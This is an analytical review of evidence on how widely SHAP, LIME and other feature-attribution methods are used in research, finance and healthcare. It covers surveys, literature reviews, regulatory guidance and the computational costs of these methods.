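|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saarela and Podgorelec, many fields | 512 | Yes | Most common local method | Second | Gradient methods, for images | Unknown | Unknown |
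| Caterson and colleagues, health records | 76 | Yes | 63 | 8 or 9 | Partial dependence, 8 to 15 | 8–16 (11–21%) | 63–76 (83–100%) |
| Aravindkumar and colleagues, healthcare | 36 | Yes | 21 | About 11 | Grad-CAM, about 12 | About 11 (31%) | 23–28 (64–78%) |
| Estrella and colleagues, lifestyle data | 65 | No | 21 | 1 | None listed | 1 (2%) | 22 (34%) |
| Zaidi and colleagues, palliative care | 121 | No | 9 | 1 | Feature importance, 45 | 1 (1%) | 9–10 (7–8%) |

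In the four reviews with usable totals, the narrow count never reaches a third, and the broad count is a majority only in the two reviews that required studies to explain their models. So even if all of SHAP counts as a surrogate method, surrogates dominate only among health researchers who explain their models, and most clearly when the data are tables.

Four of the table's five rows come from medicine, and health was the largest field in the fifth. Hospitals hold a lot of tabular data, which is where SHAP does best. The table has no row for work on text, and the same shares may not hold for a bank or an online shop.

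The rows are not independent either. The health-records review covers papers up to June 2023, and Saarela and Podgorelec's search began in January 2021, so the two overlap by two and a half years. The 2026 healthcare review also covers that whole period. A 2022 paper that used SHAP to explain a model predicting deaths from hospital records could appear in all three. Three reviews that rank SHAP first are therefore weaker evidence than three separate samples would be.

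### Studying a method and applying one

Research on explanation methods themselves covers a quite different mix of topics. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) analysed 617 explainability papers from 2023 and 2024, drawn from three leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Concept-based explanations were the most common topic, at 31%. This category includes sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into components that a person may be able to name. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to trace the computation inside a network, came second at 19%, and feature attribution and saliency maps came third at 18%.

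There is no separate figure for surrogates, but LIME and SHAP belong in the third category with Grad-CAM and the other gradient methods, so their share must be smaller than 18% unless papers on them were also counted in other categories. The categories overlap, and Moshkovitz and colleagues suspect that many papers on sparse autoencoders also count as mechanistic interpretability.

LIME and SHAP can remain in use even if few conference papers are about them, because conferences reward new ideas. Of the 617 papers, 77% proposed a new explanation method, and researchers have less to propose about a mature tool with good software. Similarly, medical researchers run t-tests every day, but a statistician is unlikely to have a paper about the t-test accepted at a conference.

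Moshkovitz and colleagues first selected papers whose abstracts contained "explainability", "explainable", "interpretability" or "interpretable", then used a large language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to keep only those whose main claim was to study the explainability of machine-learning models. A paper that introduces a better image classifier and uses SHAP to check it would be excluded at the second step, so the 18% doesn't measure how often even machine-learning researchers use these tools in their own work.

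Saarela and Podgorelec, by contrast, excluded conference papers and articles that presented a new method without a specific application. Their sample therefore shares almost no papers with the conference sample, and the two results don't conflict. Researchers in applied fields can keep using SHAP while specialists study concepts and circuits inside networks.

The subject matter also differs. In the conference sample, 46% of the papers demonstrated applications in computer vision and 26% in language processing. Moshkovitz and colleagues found broadly similar trends at CVPR and ACL, the leading conferences for those two subjects. Researchers can often examine the internal workings of a network that processes images or text, and its individual inputs are pixels or words that mean little alone. A hospital table has a few dozen columns with names like "age" and "blood pressure", so a chart that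 scores each column is easy to read.

The percentages are approximate because Gemini also coded the papers, answering 20 yes-or-no questions about each one. To check its answers, the researchers answered 25 randomly chosen questions by hand and agreed with it on 22, or 88%. With so few checks, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be between about 70% and 96%.

Errors of this kind can inflate the reported share of a rare topic. Suppose a topic appears in 10% of papers, and the coder gives the wrong answer 12% of the time. It correctly identifies papers on the topic amounting to 8.8% of the total, but it also wrongly adds 12% of the other papers, or 10.8% of the total. The reported share is 19.6%, nearly double the true one. The actual error rate must have varied between questions, since Gemini put only 2% of the papers under data attribution, which traces a prediction back to training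 examples. A uniform error rate of 12% would have produced a much larger figure. Still, the second and third topics, at 19% and 18%, are too close to rank reliably. The 12-point lead of concept-based explanations is more likely to be real, though its exact size is uncertain.

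## What practitioners report using, and their reasons

Most models that companies run never appear in a paper, and neither do their explanations. A bank has little to gain from publishing an account of its fraud model, and fraudsters might learn from it. Reasons for using explanations may also differ, since a researcher may add a SHAP chart because reviewers expect one, while an engineer may use the same chart briefly to find an error in the data. Asking practitioners is the most direct way to find out what they use, but the answers depend heavily on who replies and how the question is worded.

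### Deployed systems in 2019

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) draws on interviews with about fifty people from about thirty organisations. Around twenty were data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. Most of them struggled with debugging and wanted to know why a model did badly on certain inputs, or whether 5 features might work as well as 60. Some also wanted warnings when the data drifted, reasons to give to customers, or evidence for the internal audits that financial regulators require.

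The other thirty or so described what their organisations had already done. Feature attribution was the most common technique, and Shapley values were its most common form. Bhatt and colleagues list eight deployed uses, six of which are feature attribution. Machine-learning engineers read the explanations in five of the eight, and loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators read them in the other three. None of the explanations was aimed at the people affected by the decisions.

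One company in the study helped lenders explain their credit models. After data scientists trained a model, risk analysts reviewed its Shapley values before launch to check that it relied on the features a person would use. Customer-support staff could also turn the values into percentages, as in "55% of the decision was decided by your age". Each percentage is the absolute value of one feature's Shapley value divided by the sum of the absolute values for all features, so the 30 and 20 points in the earlier loan example would become 60% and 40%. The company hoped to eventually show applicants the explanations directly, but had not done so.

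Several problems kept explanations from reaching the public. Experts often disagreed with the explanations, sometimes because the model had learned a spurious correlation. Some kinds took too long to compute in real time, and others risked revealing private data.

The same company had tried LIME and found its explanations unexpected and counterintuitive. Bhatt and colleagues plausibly connect this with LIME's sampling problems. But a faithful explanation of a badly trained model should also look odd, so a firm that picks the tool with the most sensible-looking output may be picking the one that hides its model's faults.

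Three of the eight uses had another test, called completeness, which checks whether the credits add up to the prediction. SHAP's credits do by construction and LIME's usually don't, so anyone choosing between the two on this test will choose SHAP without needing to look at any explanations.

No interviewee reported deploying a global technique, although some had studied such techniques in research. Bhatt and colleagues count simpler models learned from complex ones as global techniques, so the reported deployments included no global surrogate trees. More than half of the organisations favoured influence functions for tracing a prediction back to training examples, but only one had deployed them. A survey of preferred methods would therefore have greatly overstated their use.

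Most of the organisations that had deployed explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for the field, and about half were academic or non-profit bodies. They were probably more interested in explanation than the average company, so the study is best read as a record of early adopters. Two years after SHAP's publication, they already used it more than LIME.

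### What UK financial firms told their regulators

*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) is a much larger source, a survey by two regulators, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Of the 118 firms that replied, 75% already used AI, and 81% of those used some method to explain it. The most popular methods were feature importance (72%) and Shapley values (64%). More than half of the firms used three or more methods.

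The wording leaves it unclear whether the 64% is a share of all firms using AI or only of those that explain their models. If it is a share of all firms using AI, then 64% of those firms and 48% of all respondents use Shapley values. If it is a share of only those that explain their models, the figures are 52% and 39%. Either way, most firms that use AI use Shapley values, which is the best evidence from industry that SHAP is widespread.

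The survey gives much less information about the narrow count, which covers only methods that fit a surrogate. The Bank of England names only the two most popular methods, so LIME's share could be anything up to that of Shapley values. Gradient boosting was the most common type of model, with 32% of reported uses, so the Shapley values may often have come from TreeSHAP, which doesn't fit a surrogate.

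These are also counts of firms, not models. Large international banks reported a median of 49 AI uses each, and a bank that ran SHAP on one of them would count as much as a bank that ran it on all 49. The firms were answering their own regulators, which gave them a reason to list every safeguard they had.

The figures may already be dated. The two regulators published a new survey in October 2026, and Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary, puts generative AI at 56% of reported AI systems. In 2024, foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most generative AI, made up 17% of reported uses. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the respondents and the scope of the questions changed between the surveys, and that the results describe only the participating firms. Still, with a shift this large,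 the share of firms using SHAP could stay at 64% while the share of systems explained with it falls steeply. A firm that adds forty chatbots and keeps one credit model with a SHAP chart still counts as a firm that uses SHAP.

### Forty-three survey answers and fifteen interviews

Besides analysing conference papers, Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 43 people who had worked with explanations. Nine had used only models that are readable by design. The main results cover the other 34, who had used post-hoc methods. Each respondent described a recent project and could tick several answers to most questions.

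Of the 34 respondents who had used a post-hoc method, 24 (70.6%) had used feature attribution. Concept-based explanations followed at 29.4%, then counterfactual explanations at 26.5%, explanations written by language models at 23.5%, mechanistic interpretability at 11.8% and data attribution at 8.8%. Among all 43 respondents, readable models were second only to feature attribution. Eighteen (41.9%) had used a readable model, nine of them alongside a post-hoc method, compared with 24 (55.8%) who had used feature attribution.

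This is hardly a survey of practitioners, since 70.6% of the 34 respondents worked in academia and six (17.6%) worked in industry. The question's wording, "did you use / study", also covers methods that respondents only studied in the project, so someone who wrote a paper criticising LIME could truthfully tick feature attribution.

The published results give no separate figures for LIME or SHAP, but the totals set an upper limit on them. The 24 mentions of feature attribution covered 16 techniques. If 14 of these were neither LIME nor SHAP, and each was mentioned at least once, LIME and SHAP had at most 10 mentions between them. That would be 29% of the 34 respondents, far below the share for feature attribution as a whole.

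This limit could be wrong in two ways. Moshkovitz and colleagues may have recorded one mention per person even when someone named several tools, since 24 is also the number of people who used feature attribution. Some of the 16 techniques could also be versions of SHAP, such as KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP, which would make SHAP's total higher. Even so, the results are not enough to show that most of these people used a surrogate.

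For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed 15 specialists in language processing between December 2023 and September 2024. Eight had used SHAP, seven LIME and six gradient-based methods. Their projects included detecting hate speech, matching CVs to jobs and explaining why a model accepted or rejected an insurance claim. One interviewee used decision trees to classify text directly, not as surrogates for another model.

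Seven of the 15 interviewees therefore belong in the narrow count, the highest share in any source discussed so far. Dhaini and colleagues state that every interviewee used SHAP, LIME or both, which would put all 15 in the broad count. But the user counts for the two methods, eight and seven, add up to 15, so this is possible only if nobody used both. If some people used both, others used neither, and the broad count is between 8 and 14.

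Dhaini and colleagues invited 94 experts, of whom 14 agreed to an interview, and found a fifteenth through a referral. They looked for people with experience in explaining language models, so the study can't show how many language specialists explain their models at all. Their overview lists ten interviewees from industry and five from academia, but their discussion of limitations gives nine and six. The difference may come from how they classified a data scientist at a research and development lab, who could fit either group.

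The samples are also small, so the estimates are imprecise. If the 34 post-hoc users were a random sample, the true share using feature attribution could plausibly be between 54% and 83%. For SHAP among language specialists (8 out of 15), the range is 30% to 75%, and SHAP led LIME by only one person. Neither sample was random, so the real uncertainty is greater than these ranges suggest. Interviews with 15 people are a good way to find the kinds of problems practitioners meet, but a poor way to rank two tools.

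### Feature attribution leads, but surrogates may not

| Source | Who answered | Feature attribution | Shapley values, including SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhatt and colleagues | About 30 people at about 20 organisations | Most common | Most common form | No total given |
| Bank of England, 2024 | 118 firms | At least 72% | 64% | No total given |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 34 users of post-hoc methods | 70.6% | No total given | No total given |
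| Dhaini and colleagues | 15 language specialists | All or nearly all | 8 of 15 | 7 of 15 |

Feature attribution ranks first in all four sources. This agreement is more convincing than any of the percentages, because the respondents range from British insurers to academic computer scientists and each team asked in a different way.

Gradient methods, permutation importance and a tree's built-in importance also give each feature a number, but none of them fits a surrogate. The Bank of England lists feature importance and Shapley values as separate methods, and feature importance, the more popular of the two, has no particular connection to surrogates.

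Feature attribution's lead implies a lead for surrogates only if most feature attribution is done with SHAP and all of SHAP counts as a surrogate. The Bank's figures give some support to the first assumption in finance, but it looks doubtful in the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, because respondents named so many techniques. The second assumption is a matter of definition and can't be settled with survey data. For the narrow count, the only usable figure in the table is LIME's 7 out of 15, from a group chosen for its experience with explaining text models.

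### Reasons people give

Moshkovitz and colleagues also asked why people had chosen their particular method. Of the 34 users of post-hoc methods, 18 (52.9%) ticked that it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 (47.1%) that it was popular, 10 (29.4%) that rigorous research and testing backed it, and 8 (23.5%) that it had a user-friendly interface. The two-person difference between ease and popularity is too small to be meaningful. The gap between either of them and rigour is wider, and there is some reason to think it is real. Citing rigour makes a researcher look good and citing popularity is slightly embarrassing, so more honest answers might have widened the gap.

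These figures cover more than LIME and SHAP, so they don't show why those two methods spread. The respondents named 40 methods in total, and the 52.9% includes people who were explaining their choice of a concept-based method or a language model's own account of its answer. The nine people who used only readable models gave nearly the same answers on ease (55.6%) and popularity (44.4%). If people give these reasons for everything they use, the reasons can't explain why one method has more users than another. The nine did differ on rigour, which six of them cited, but the group is too small to support much of a conclusion.

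A stated reason can also be true without being the underlying cause. Suppose two methods work equally well, but one came out a year earlier and gained more users, who wrote tutorials and fixed bugs. A newcomer tries both, finds the older one easier and ticks "easy to implement", but it is easier because of its head start. Similarly, popularity may explain why the next person picks SHAP, but not how SHAP became popular.

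Some causes of a method's use are unlikely to come up on a questionnaire. A research scientist told Bhatt and colleagues that "explainability was strongly advised and marketed by higher-ups", and for some organisations it had become a formality. An analyst in that position may be using a method that a manager or software supplier chose. To separate such causes from the reasons people give, researchers would need to observe a change, for example by counting how many people use a method before and after a popular software package includes it.

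People's reasons for wanting explanations vary more from one source to the next. In the interviews by Dhaini and colleagues, 13 of the 15 specialists gave reasons related to justifying a model's decisions, such as winning the trust of users or clients, and seven had worked on projects where explanation was a main requirement. Among Moshkovitz and colleagues' respondents, 58.8% mentioned understanding patterns in data, 58.8% building trust, and 52.9% debugging. Only 8.8%, or three people, mentioned complying with regulations. Because 70.6% of the respondents were academics, that low figure is weak evidence about banks, where Bhatt and colleagues found that every deployed model had to pass an internal audit.

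The intended readers may also have changed since 2019. Half of Moshkovitz and colleagues' 34 respondents meant their explanations for experts in other fields and 29.4% for non-experts, although 61.8% still listed machine-learning researchers and practitioners. These figures describe intended readers, whereas Bhatt and colleagues asked about explanations already in use. The lender-facing company in their study also intended to reach the public one day.

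*Reducing Labeling Effort in Architecture Technical Debt Detection through Active Learning* (2026) asked experts to compare LIME and SHAP explanations of a model that detects design shortcuts in software. Half preferred LIME, citing its clarity and ease of use, and a tenth found the two equally effective. LIME had the higher average score on most of the goals they rated, including trustworthiness (3.40 against 3.10), while SHAP was slightly ahead on informativeness (3.50 against 3.30). One expert thought SHAP's plot was more confusing for people without a background in machine learning, but found that its highlighted text gave better insight into the model. The comparison covered only one task, with text as its input. Still, it suggests that users don't simply adopt the tool they find clearest, since SHAP had a large lead in the health-records review.

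Clinicians' opinions are similarly indirect evidence. *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (2025) collected ratings of several explanation methods from 32 clinical practitioners, 78% of them nurses. Their views on which explanations are understandable could help a hospital choose between systems, but they don't show which methods hospitals use, and nurses seldom choose the software.

### Helpful, but not sufficient

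The two recent studies appear to contradict each other on whether users are satisfied. Of the 34 users of post-hoc methods in Moshkovitz and colleagues' study, 76.5% said the methods had helped at least moderately. Of the 15 specialists in Dhaini and colleagues' study, 4 said the methods they used were sufficient for their goals and 11 said they were not.

The most likely explanation is the wording. A method can help with a goal and still fall short of it, so the same person could give both answers. The 76.5% combines 44.1% who said the methods helped significantly and 32.4% who said moderately. If only the first group would have called their methods sufficient, the comparison is between 15 out of 34 and 4 out of 15, a gap that could easily be due to chance in samples this small. The tasks also differ, since everyone in the second study worked with text, where large models make SHAP and LIME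 slow and require a lot of computing power.

Both figures also leave out people who gave up on these methods. An engineer who tried LIME, got a different answer on every run and went back to reading error logs has little reason to answer a survey about explanation methods. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who found explanations useful may have been more likely to take part.

It is also unclear how the respondents knew that the explanations had helped. In the same survey, 15 of the 34 people in the group (44.1%) reported that they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, while 26 said the methods helped at least moderately, so at least 7 must have given both answers. Those people may still have been right about the benefit, since an explanation that leads someone to a bug has helped even if its numbers were inaccurate.

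The most common way to check an explanation was to compare it with expert knowledge (44.1%), ahead of sanity checks (38.2%) and quantitative metrics (35.3%). Only 11.8% ran a user study. Another 14.7% did no check but expected the explanations to be correct because they matched their existing beliefs. Comparing an explanation with expert knowledge tests the model and the explanation together. If a loan officer agrees with a SHAP chart that ranks missed payments first, the chart may accurately describe a sensible model, or it may be wrong about a model that relies on postcodes.

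The language specialists reported the same difficulty. Some said the field has no agreed metrics, and others had no benchmark to use when two methods gave different explanations. Human-written explanations could be the standard, but they are costly to collect, and they record why a person would have made the decision, which may not be why the model made it.

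## Why the tools suit common models and workflows

About half of Moshkovitz and colleagues' respondents chose their method because it was easy or popular, but that doesn't explain what made it easy or popular. The likely causes are how much access to the model a tool needs, how long it takes to run, what software comes with it and what regulators ask for. An advantage can explain why people prefer a tool to its rivals only if the rivals lack it. Even then, showing that people chose the tool for that reason requires further evidence, which is scarce.

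### A prediction function is enough

LIME and KernelSHAP need only a model's prediction function. An analyst who has written code to explain a random forest can therefore use it to explain a neural network, or a credit-scoring model licensed from a vendor, by substituting that model's prediction function. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, call model-agnostic methods more versatile for this reason.

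Salih and colleagues trained four kinds of model to predict whether 500 airline passengers were satisfied, using 22 features, and ranked each model's features with SHAP. Travel class ranked first for logistic regression and a support vector machine, in-flight wifi for boosted trees, and online boarding for a single decision tree. They could not have made this comparison with a tree's built-in importance scores, because a support vector machine has no equivalent.

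Query access matters most when a firm can't see inside the model. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, half the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used because it came from third parties (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025, *Managing explanations*). Such a firm can still run LIME or KernelSHAP if the vendor allows thousands of queries for each explanation.

Not needing the model's internals gives LIME and SHAP an advantage over gradient methods, which don't work on a random forest or on a model that the vendor keeps secret. The reviews fit this, since Grad-CAM, a gradient method, does best on image networks whose internals researchers can access. But those studies also use a different type of data from the others, so access is only a plausible cause. Access also can't explain a lead over permutation importance or partial dependence plots, which don't need the model's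 internals either.

Unlike KernelSHAP and LIME, TreeSHAP lacks the advantage of being model-agnostic, according to a table in *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2021). SHAP's reputation for working on any model therefore comes from KernelSHAP, and that for speed mostly from TreeSHAP.

### Counting the runs

Exact Shapley values for M features need the model's output for all 2^M subsets of the features, while KernelSHAP samples some of them. *Shaping Up SHAP* (2023) gives the recommended number of samples as 2M + 2^11, which is 2,088 for 20 features. LIME often draws 5,000 samples regardless of the number of features, and TreeSHAP doesn't call the prediction function.

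| Method | 10 features | 20 features | 40 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 1,024 sets | 1,048,576 sets | About 1.1 trillion sets |
| KernelSHAP, recommended number | All 1,024 sets | 2,088 sets | 2,128 sets |
| LIME with 5,000 samples | 5,000 runs | 5,000 runs | 5,000 runs |
| TreeSHAP | No runs | No runs | No runs |

KernelSHAP can run the model many times for each set of features. It fills in the missing features from a background, a sample of records from the data. With 100 background records, it builds 100 versions of the case for each set and averages the outputs, so 20 features take 208,800 runs. With 500 records they take 1,044,000, about as many as there are possible sets of 20 features. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) used a background of 500 for its SHAP explanations and then tried 2,000, which made no significant difference to how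 well the explanations matched the relationships built into its artificial data. Analysts can therefore probably often keep the background small.

KernelSHAP is usually fast enough to explain a single prediction from a table of data. *Shaping Up SHAP* timed it on four datasets with three kinds of model, and the average explanation took between 0.06 and 0.64 seconds, compared with 0.1 to 7.4 seconds for exact values. *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* (2024) timed KernelSHAP on gradient-boosted trees for six datasets, and every explanation took less than half a second.

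Explaining a whole dataset takes much longer. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) studied a boosted-tree model of kidney disease with 333 features and 10,745 patient visits. They estimated that computing precise SHAP values by sampling would take 1.8 days of processor time, or about 14 seconds per visit if that figure covers every visit. Interaction values, which also divide the credit among pairs of features, would take 3.3 years. Both figures are lower limits because they include only the time spent running the model and assume a single background record. The researchers report that TreeSHAP, which they developed, was thousands of times faster and gave exact values. Although they were testing their own method, its design makes a large difference in speed unsurprising.

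### Whether LIME is faster for tree models

Salih and colleagues nevertheless claim that "LIME is much faster than SHAP especially with tree-based models". For boosted trees this looks wrong. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) gives TreeSHAP's running time as proportional to

T × L × D²

where T is the number of trees, L is the largest number of leaves on any tree and D is the greatest depth. Take 1,000 trees with 64 leaves and a depth of 6, which is a typical shape for boosting. TreeSHAP needs about 1,000 × 64 × 36 = 2.3 million steps. A single prediction follows one path down each tree, which takes 6,000 steps, so LIME's 5,000 predictions take 30 million before it has fitted anything. KernelSHAP's 2,088 sets take 12.5 million steps with one background record and 1.25 billion with 100.

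These totals don't predict run times exactly, because a step in one algorithm may take longer than a step in another, but they agree with one measurement. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) compared LIME with TreeSHAP on XGBoost and found that LIME took far longer, which it attributes to LIME having to train a new local model for every case.

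With deep trees, TreeSHAP can instead need more steps than LIME. Random forests usually grow much deeper trees than boosting does. For a forest of 100 trees, each 20 levels deep with 10,000 leaves, TreeSHAP needs 100 × 10,000 × 20² = 400 million steps. LIME's 5,000 predictions need 100 × 20 × 5,000 = 10 million steps, one-fortieth as many by this count.

TreeSHAP can be much faster on some tree models than on others, so "SHAP is fast on trees" is too broad a claim. In *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, Tolay (2026) trained several models to detect attacks on internet-connected devices from 39 features of network traffic. For 5,000 records, TreeSHAP took 1.5 seconds with XGBoost and 701 seconds with a random forest, or about 0.3 and 140 milliseconds per record. Tolay did not time LIME, so the results don't show whether it would have been faster on the random forest.

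He also tried explaining only some of the predictions. On test data with equal numbers of attacks and harmless records, this reduced computing by 28% to 32% while still explaining about 90% of the attacks the models had missed. The reduction was much smaller when attacks made up most of the traffic.

Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for deep trees. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) replaces D² with D, which divides the number of steps by 20 for a tree with 20 levels. An earlier method, Fast TreeSHAP v2, achieves a similar reduction by preparing a table for each tree in advance, but the table has on the order of L × 2^D entries, or about 4,000 for the boosted tree above and ten billion for the forest tree.

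The claim by Salih and colleagues is more reasonable for models that aren't trees. In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (2023), LIME took about 6 hours to explain a collection of artificial models and SHAP took about 18. Both were much faster than partial dependence, which took six days, and MAPLE, another method that fits local linear models, which ran past a limit of two weeks.

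### From a trained model to a chart

Suppose a lender has trained a gradient-boosted model on 10,000 past applications. The analyst gives the model and the applications to SHAP's tree explainer, which returns a table of SHAP values with a row for each application and a column for each feature. One more command draws a summary plot. Each feature has its own line, with a dot for each application. A dot lies to the right if the feature raised that applicant's score and to the left if it lowered it. The dot's colour shows whether the feature's own value was high or low.

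A simpler bar chart averages the absolute SHAP values for each feature, but it can hide rare, large effects. Suppose that, among 100 applicants, income raises half of the scores by 3.8 points and lowers the other half by 3.8, while the record of past bankruptcies raises five scores by 38 points and lowers the other 95 by 2. Both features have an average absolute value of 3.8, so their bars are equally long. The summary plot shows two clusters of dots for income, and five dots far to the right for bankruptcies. Lundberg and colleagues found many such effects when they explained a model of death risk for 14,407 Americans. Some medical tests mattered little on average but a great deal for a few people.

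The same table of values can produce other charts, such as a dependence plot, which plots each person's value for one feature against its SHAP value. In the mortality model, a blood pressure of 180 added more risk for younger people than for older ones, a difference that a partial dependence plot averages away.

Lundberg and colleagues also used SHAP values to monitor a model that predicted how long hospital procedures would last. They divided the model's error, rather than its prediction, among the features. When they deliberately swapped the labels of two operating rooms, the model's overall error showed nothing unusual, but the chart for one of the rooms showed when the swap began. The charts also revealed a real fault, a period in which one hospital's records left the type of anaesthesia blank.

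TreeSHAP's speed makes these charts convenient. Explaining the lender's 10,000 applications would take about three seconds at the rate Tolay measured for XGBoost, compared with 17 minutes at 0.1 seconds each, a typical KernelSHAP time in *Shaping Up SHAP*. The comparison is rough because the models and computers differ, but most analysts would notice the extra time when they redraw a chart after every change to a model. LIME produces one chart per case. Submodular pick can choose a varied set of cases, but the user still has to read them one at a time. This may be why just over half of the SHAP papers in the health-records review did not use it to explain individual predictions.

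SHAP is also built into widely used modelling software. Lundberg and colleagues reported in 2019 that many major tree packages already included fast versions of TreeSHAP. In XGBoost and LightGBM, an option in the ordinary prediction function returns SHAP values. The same team also helped develop XGBoost itself, adding code for survival analysis that it used in its own experiments. Their paper cites a survey in which four of the five most popular machine-learning models among data scientists involved trees. A data scientist using one of those tree-based models may therefore have SHAP available before choosing an explanation method.

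Comparing SHAP with LIME gives some idea of how much all this matters. LIME appeared a year before SHAP and needs no more access to the model. Yet *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* found 181 business papers that made real use of at least one of the tools, of which 94% used SHAP and 13% used LIME. The search looked only for those two names, so the percentages don't measure how common either tool is in business research as a whole. But access and an early start can't account for SHAP's lead over LIME.

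SHAP's speed on boosted trees and its summary plot are plausible reasons for its lead over LIME, but SHAP also has a mathematical theory behind it and credits that add up to the prediction. The available counts aren't enough to separate these causes. Researchers could test the effect of speed by comparing SHAP's lead among people who use boosted trees with its lead among those who use other models on the same kind of data. If speed is the main cause, the lead should be much smaller in the second group.

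### Stars and downloads

Salih and colleagues compared how many stars ten explanation tools had on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. SHAP and LIME had the most, and both totals were rising. But a star is more like a bookmark than a record of use, because people can give one without running the software. They also seldom take stars back, so a total can keep rising while users leave.

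Downloads have a different problem, which is that they don't reliably track use. Many companies test their software automatically, and each test may reinstall every package on a fresh computer. A company that runs 50 such tests a day will download SHAP's package 18,250 times a year, even if only one employee looks at SHAP charts. It may do so even if nobody there uses SHAP, because installing one package often installs others that it depends on. An analyst who installs SHAP once and uses it every day for a year adds a single download, and one who gets SHAP values directly from XGBoost may add none. Comparing downloads for SHAP and LIME therefore partly measures how many other packages depend on each.

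Popularity can still lead to further use. According to *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, data scientists often don't know the alternatives or struggle to tell them apart, so they "end up using industry standards such as SHAP". This is a general observation, not a survey result.

### What regulators ask for

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues wrote their paper for the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, but the views in it are their own. They reviewed six documents on managing the risks of models, from authorities in Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Only a couple of them mention explainability. The others require it implicitly, for instance by requiring a bank to document a model's logic and assumptions and have people who did not build it check that it is sound. American guidance expects the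 staff who use a model to be able to question its assumptions when the results don't seem to make sense. The Emirati standard is stricter about bought-in models, requiring a firm to treat any it doesn't fully understand as unfit for purpose.

A SHAP chart can help with these duties, but so can a simpler model. The clearest mention of the tools comes from a 2025 paper by the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, summarised by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues. The paper suggests that permission to use a complex AI system could depend on also using explanation tools "such as Shapley values or LIME" and recognising their limits. It does not require these tools, and it lists other options, such as restricting insurers to simple models or adding human oversight.

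Customer-protection rules also call for reasons without naming a tool. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants who are refused credit to the specific reasons. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe principles from Singapore's financial regulator under which customers should be able to ask about AI-driven decisions, appeal them and request a review. They note that the EU AI Act has similar provisions. The EU Act does not mention SHAP or LIME.

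SHAP fits such rules conveniently. The insurance supervisors give a sample explanation in which driving history had a 40% impact on a customer's premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. In 2019, staff at the company serving lenders in Bhatt and colleagues' study could already turn Shapley values into percentages like these. But a refused borrower may learn more from a counterfactual explanation. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues give this example for people without technical knowledge: "your mortgage would have been approved if your average debt was 15% lower".

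Some advice to banks goes further than the rules. A commentary by cdbf.ch, a Swiss website on banking and financial law, recommends that banks include SHAP and LIME tests in their independent reviews of AI systems. A compliance department may well follow this suggestion. Supervisors are also developing their own tools. A&O Shearman's *BIS Innovation Hub launches Project Noor to explain AI models* (2025) describes the Hub's project with the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority to build prototypes.

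Regulation probably increases the number of firms that explain their models, but it explains their choice of SHAP less well. By 2019, six years before the insurance supervisors' paper, Shapley values were already the most common form of feature attribution in the organisations that Bhatt and colleagues interviewed. SHAP's popularity may therefore have led supervisors to name it. Health researchers also adopted SHAP, although bank supervisors have no authority over them. Official papers could now make SHAP more popular still, because a compliance officer has a good reason to choose a tool named in one.

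### Images

The practical advantages are much weaker for images. LIME may run an image network a thousand times or more to explain one photograph, while a basic gradient method needs one run forward and one backward. The backward run takes only a few times as much computation as the forward one, so the gradient method needs hundreds of times less computation than LIME. A researcher who trained the network also has full access to its internals, which removes the main reason for using a model-agnostic tool.

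The summary plot doesn't work for images either. It works for loan applications because "income" means the same thing in every row. The pixel in the top left corner may be sky in one photograph and a dog's ear in the next, so a line of dots for that pixel would mean nothing. Superpixels don't solve the problem, since each photograph has different ones.

### Language models

Text has the same difficulty as images, and large language models add others. *LIPEx* (2023) timed LIME on BERT, a 2018 language model that is tiny by current standards, using 5,000 altered copies of each text. The texts came from two collections, one labelled by emotion and the other made up of newsgroup posts. On one graphics card, an explanation took 15 seconds on average for one collection and 113 seconds for the other, presumably the newsgroup posts, which tend to be longer.

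LIME runs faster with fewer copies, and its explanations get only a little worse. *LIPEx* tested LIME on the newsgroup posts by deleting the features LIME ranked highest and checking whether BERT's classification changed. Across five versions of the test, the classification changed for 78% to 90% of posts when LIME used 5,000 copies, and for 73% to 88% when it used 1,000.

Current language models cost far more to run, and their inputs can be very long. Suppose someone wants to know which of the 2,000 words in a prompt led to an answer. KernelSHAP's recommended number of sets is 2 × 2,000 + 2,048 = 6,048, and each set takes one run if missing words can simply be deleted. At two seconds and one cent per run, the explanation takes more than three hours and costs about $60. Running requests in parallel reduces the time but not the price. If the prompt has ten paragraphs and each is treated as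 a single feature, there are only 1,024 sets. Computing exact Shapley values then takes 34 minutes and costs about $10, but the values don't show which sentence in a paragraph mattered.

A language model also gives no obvious number to divide among the words, because it returns text rather than a score like a credit model's. One option is to keep the original answer fixed and measure how its probability changes as words are removed from the prompt, but this works only if the provider releases the probabilities. The other is to generate a new answer each time and score how similar it is to the original, but the result then depends on the measure of similarity.

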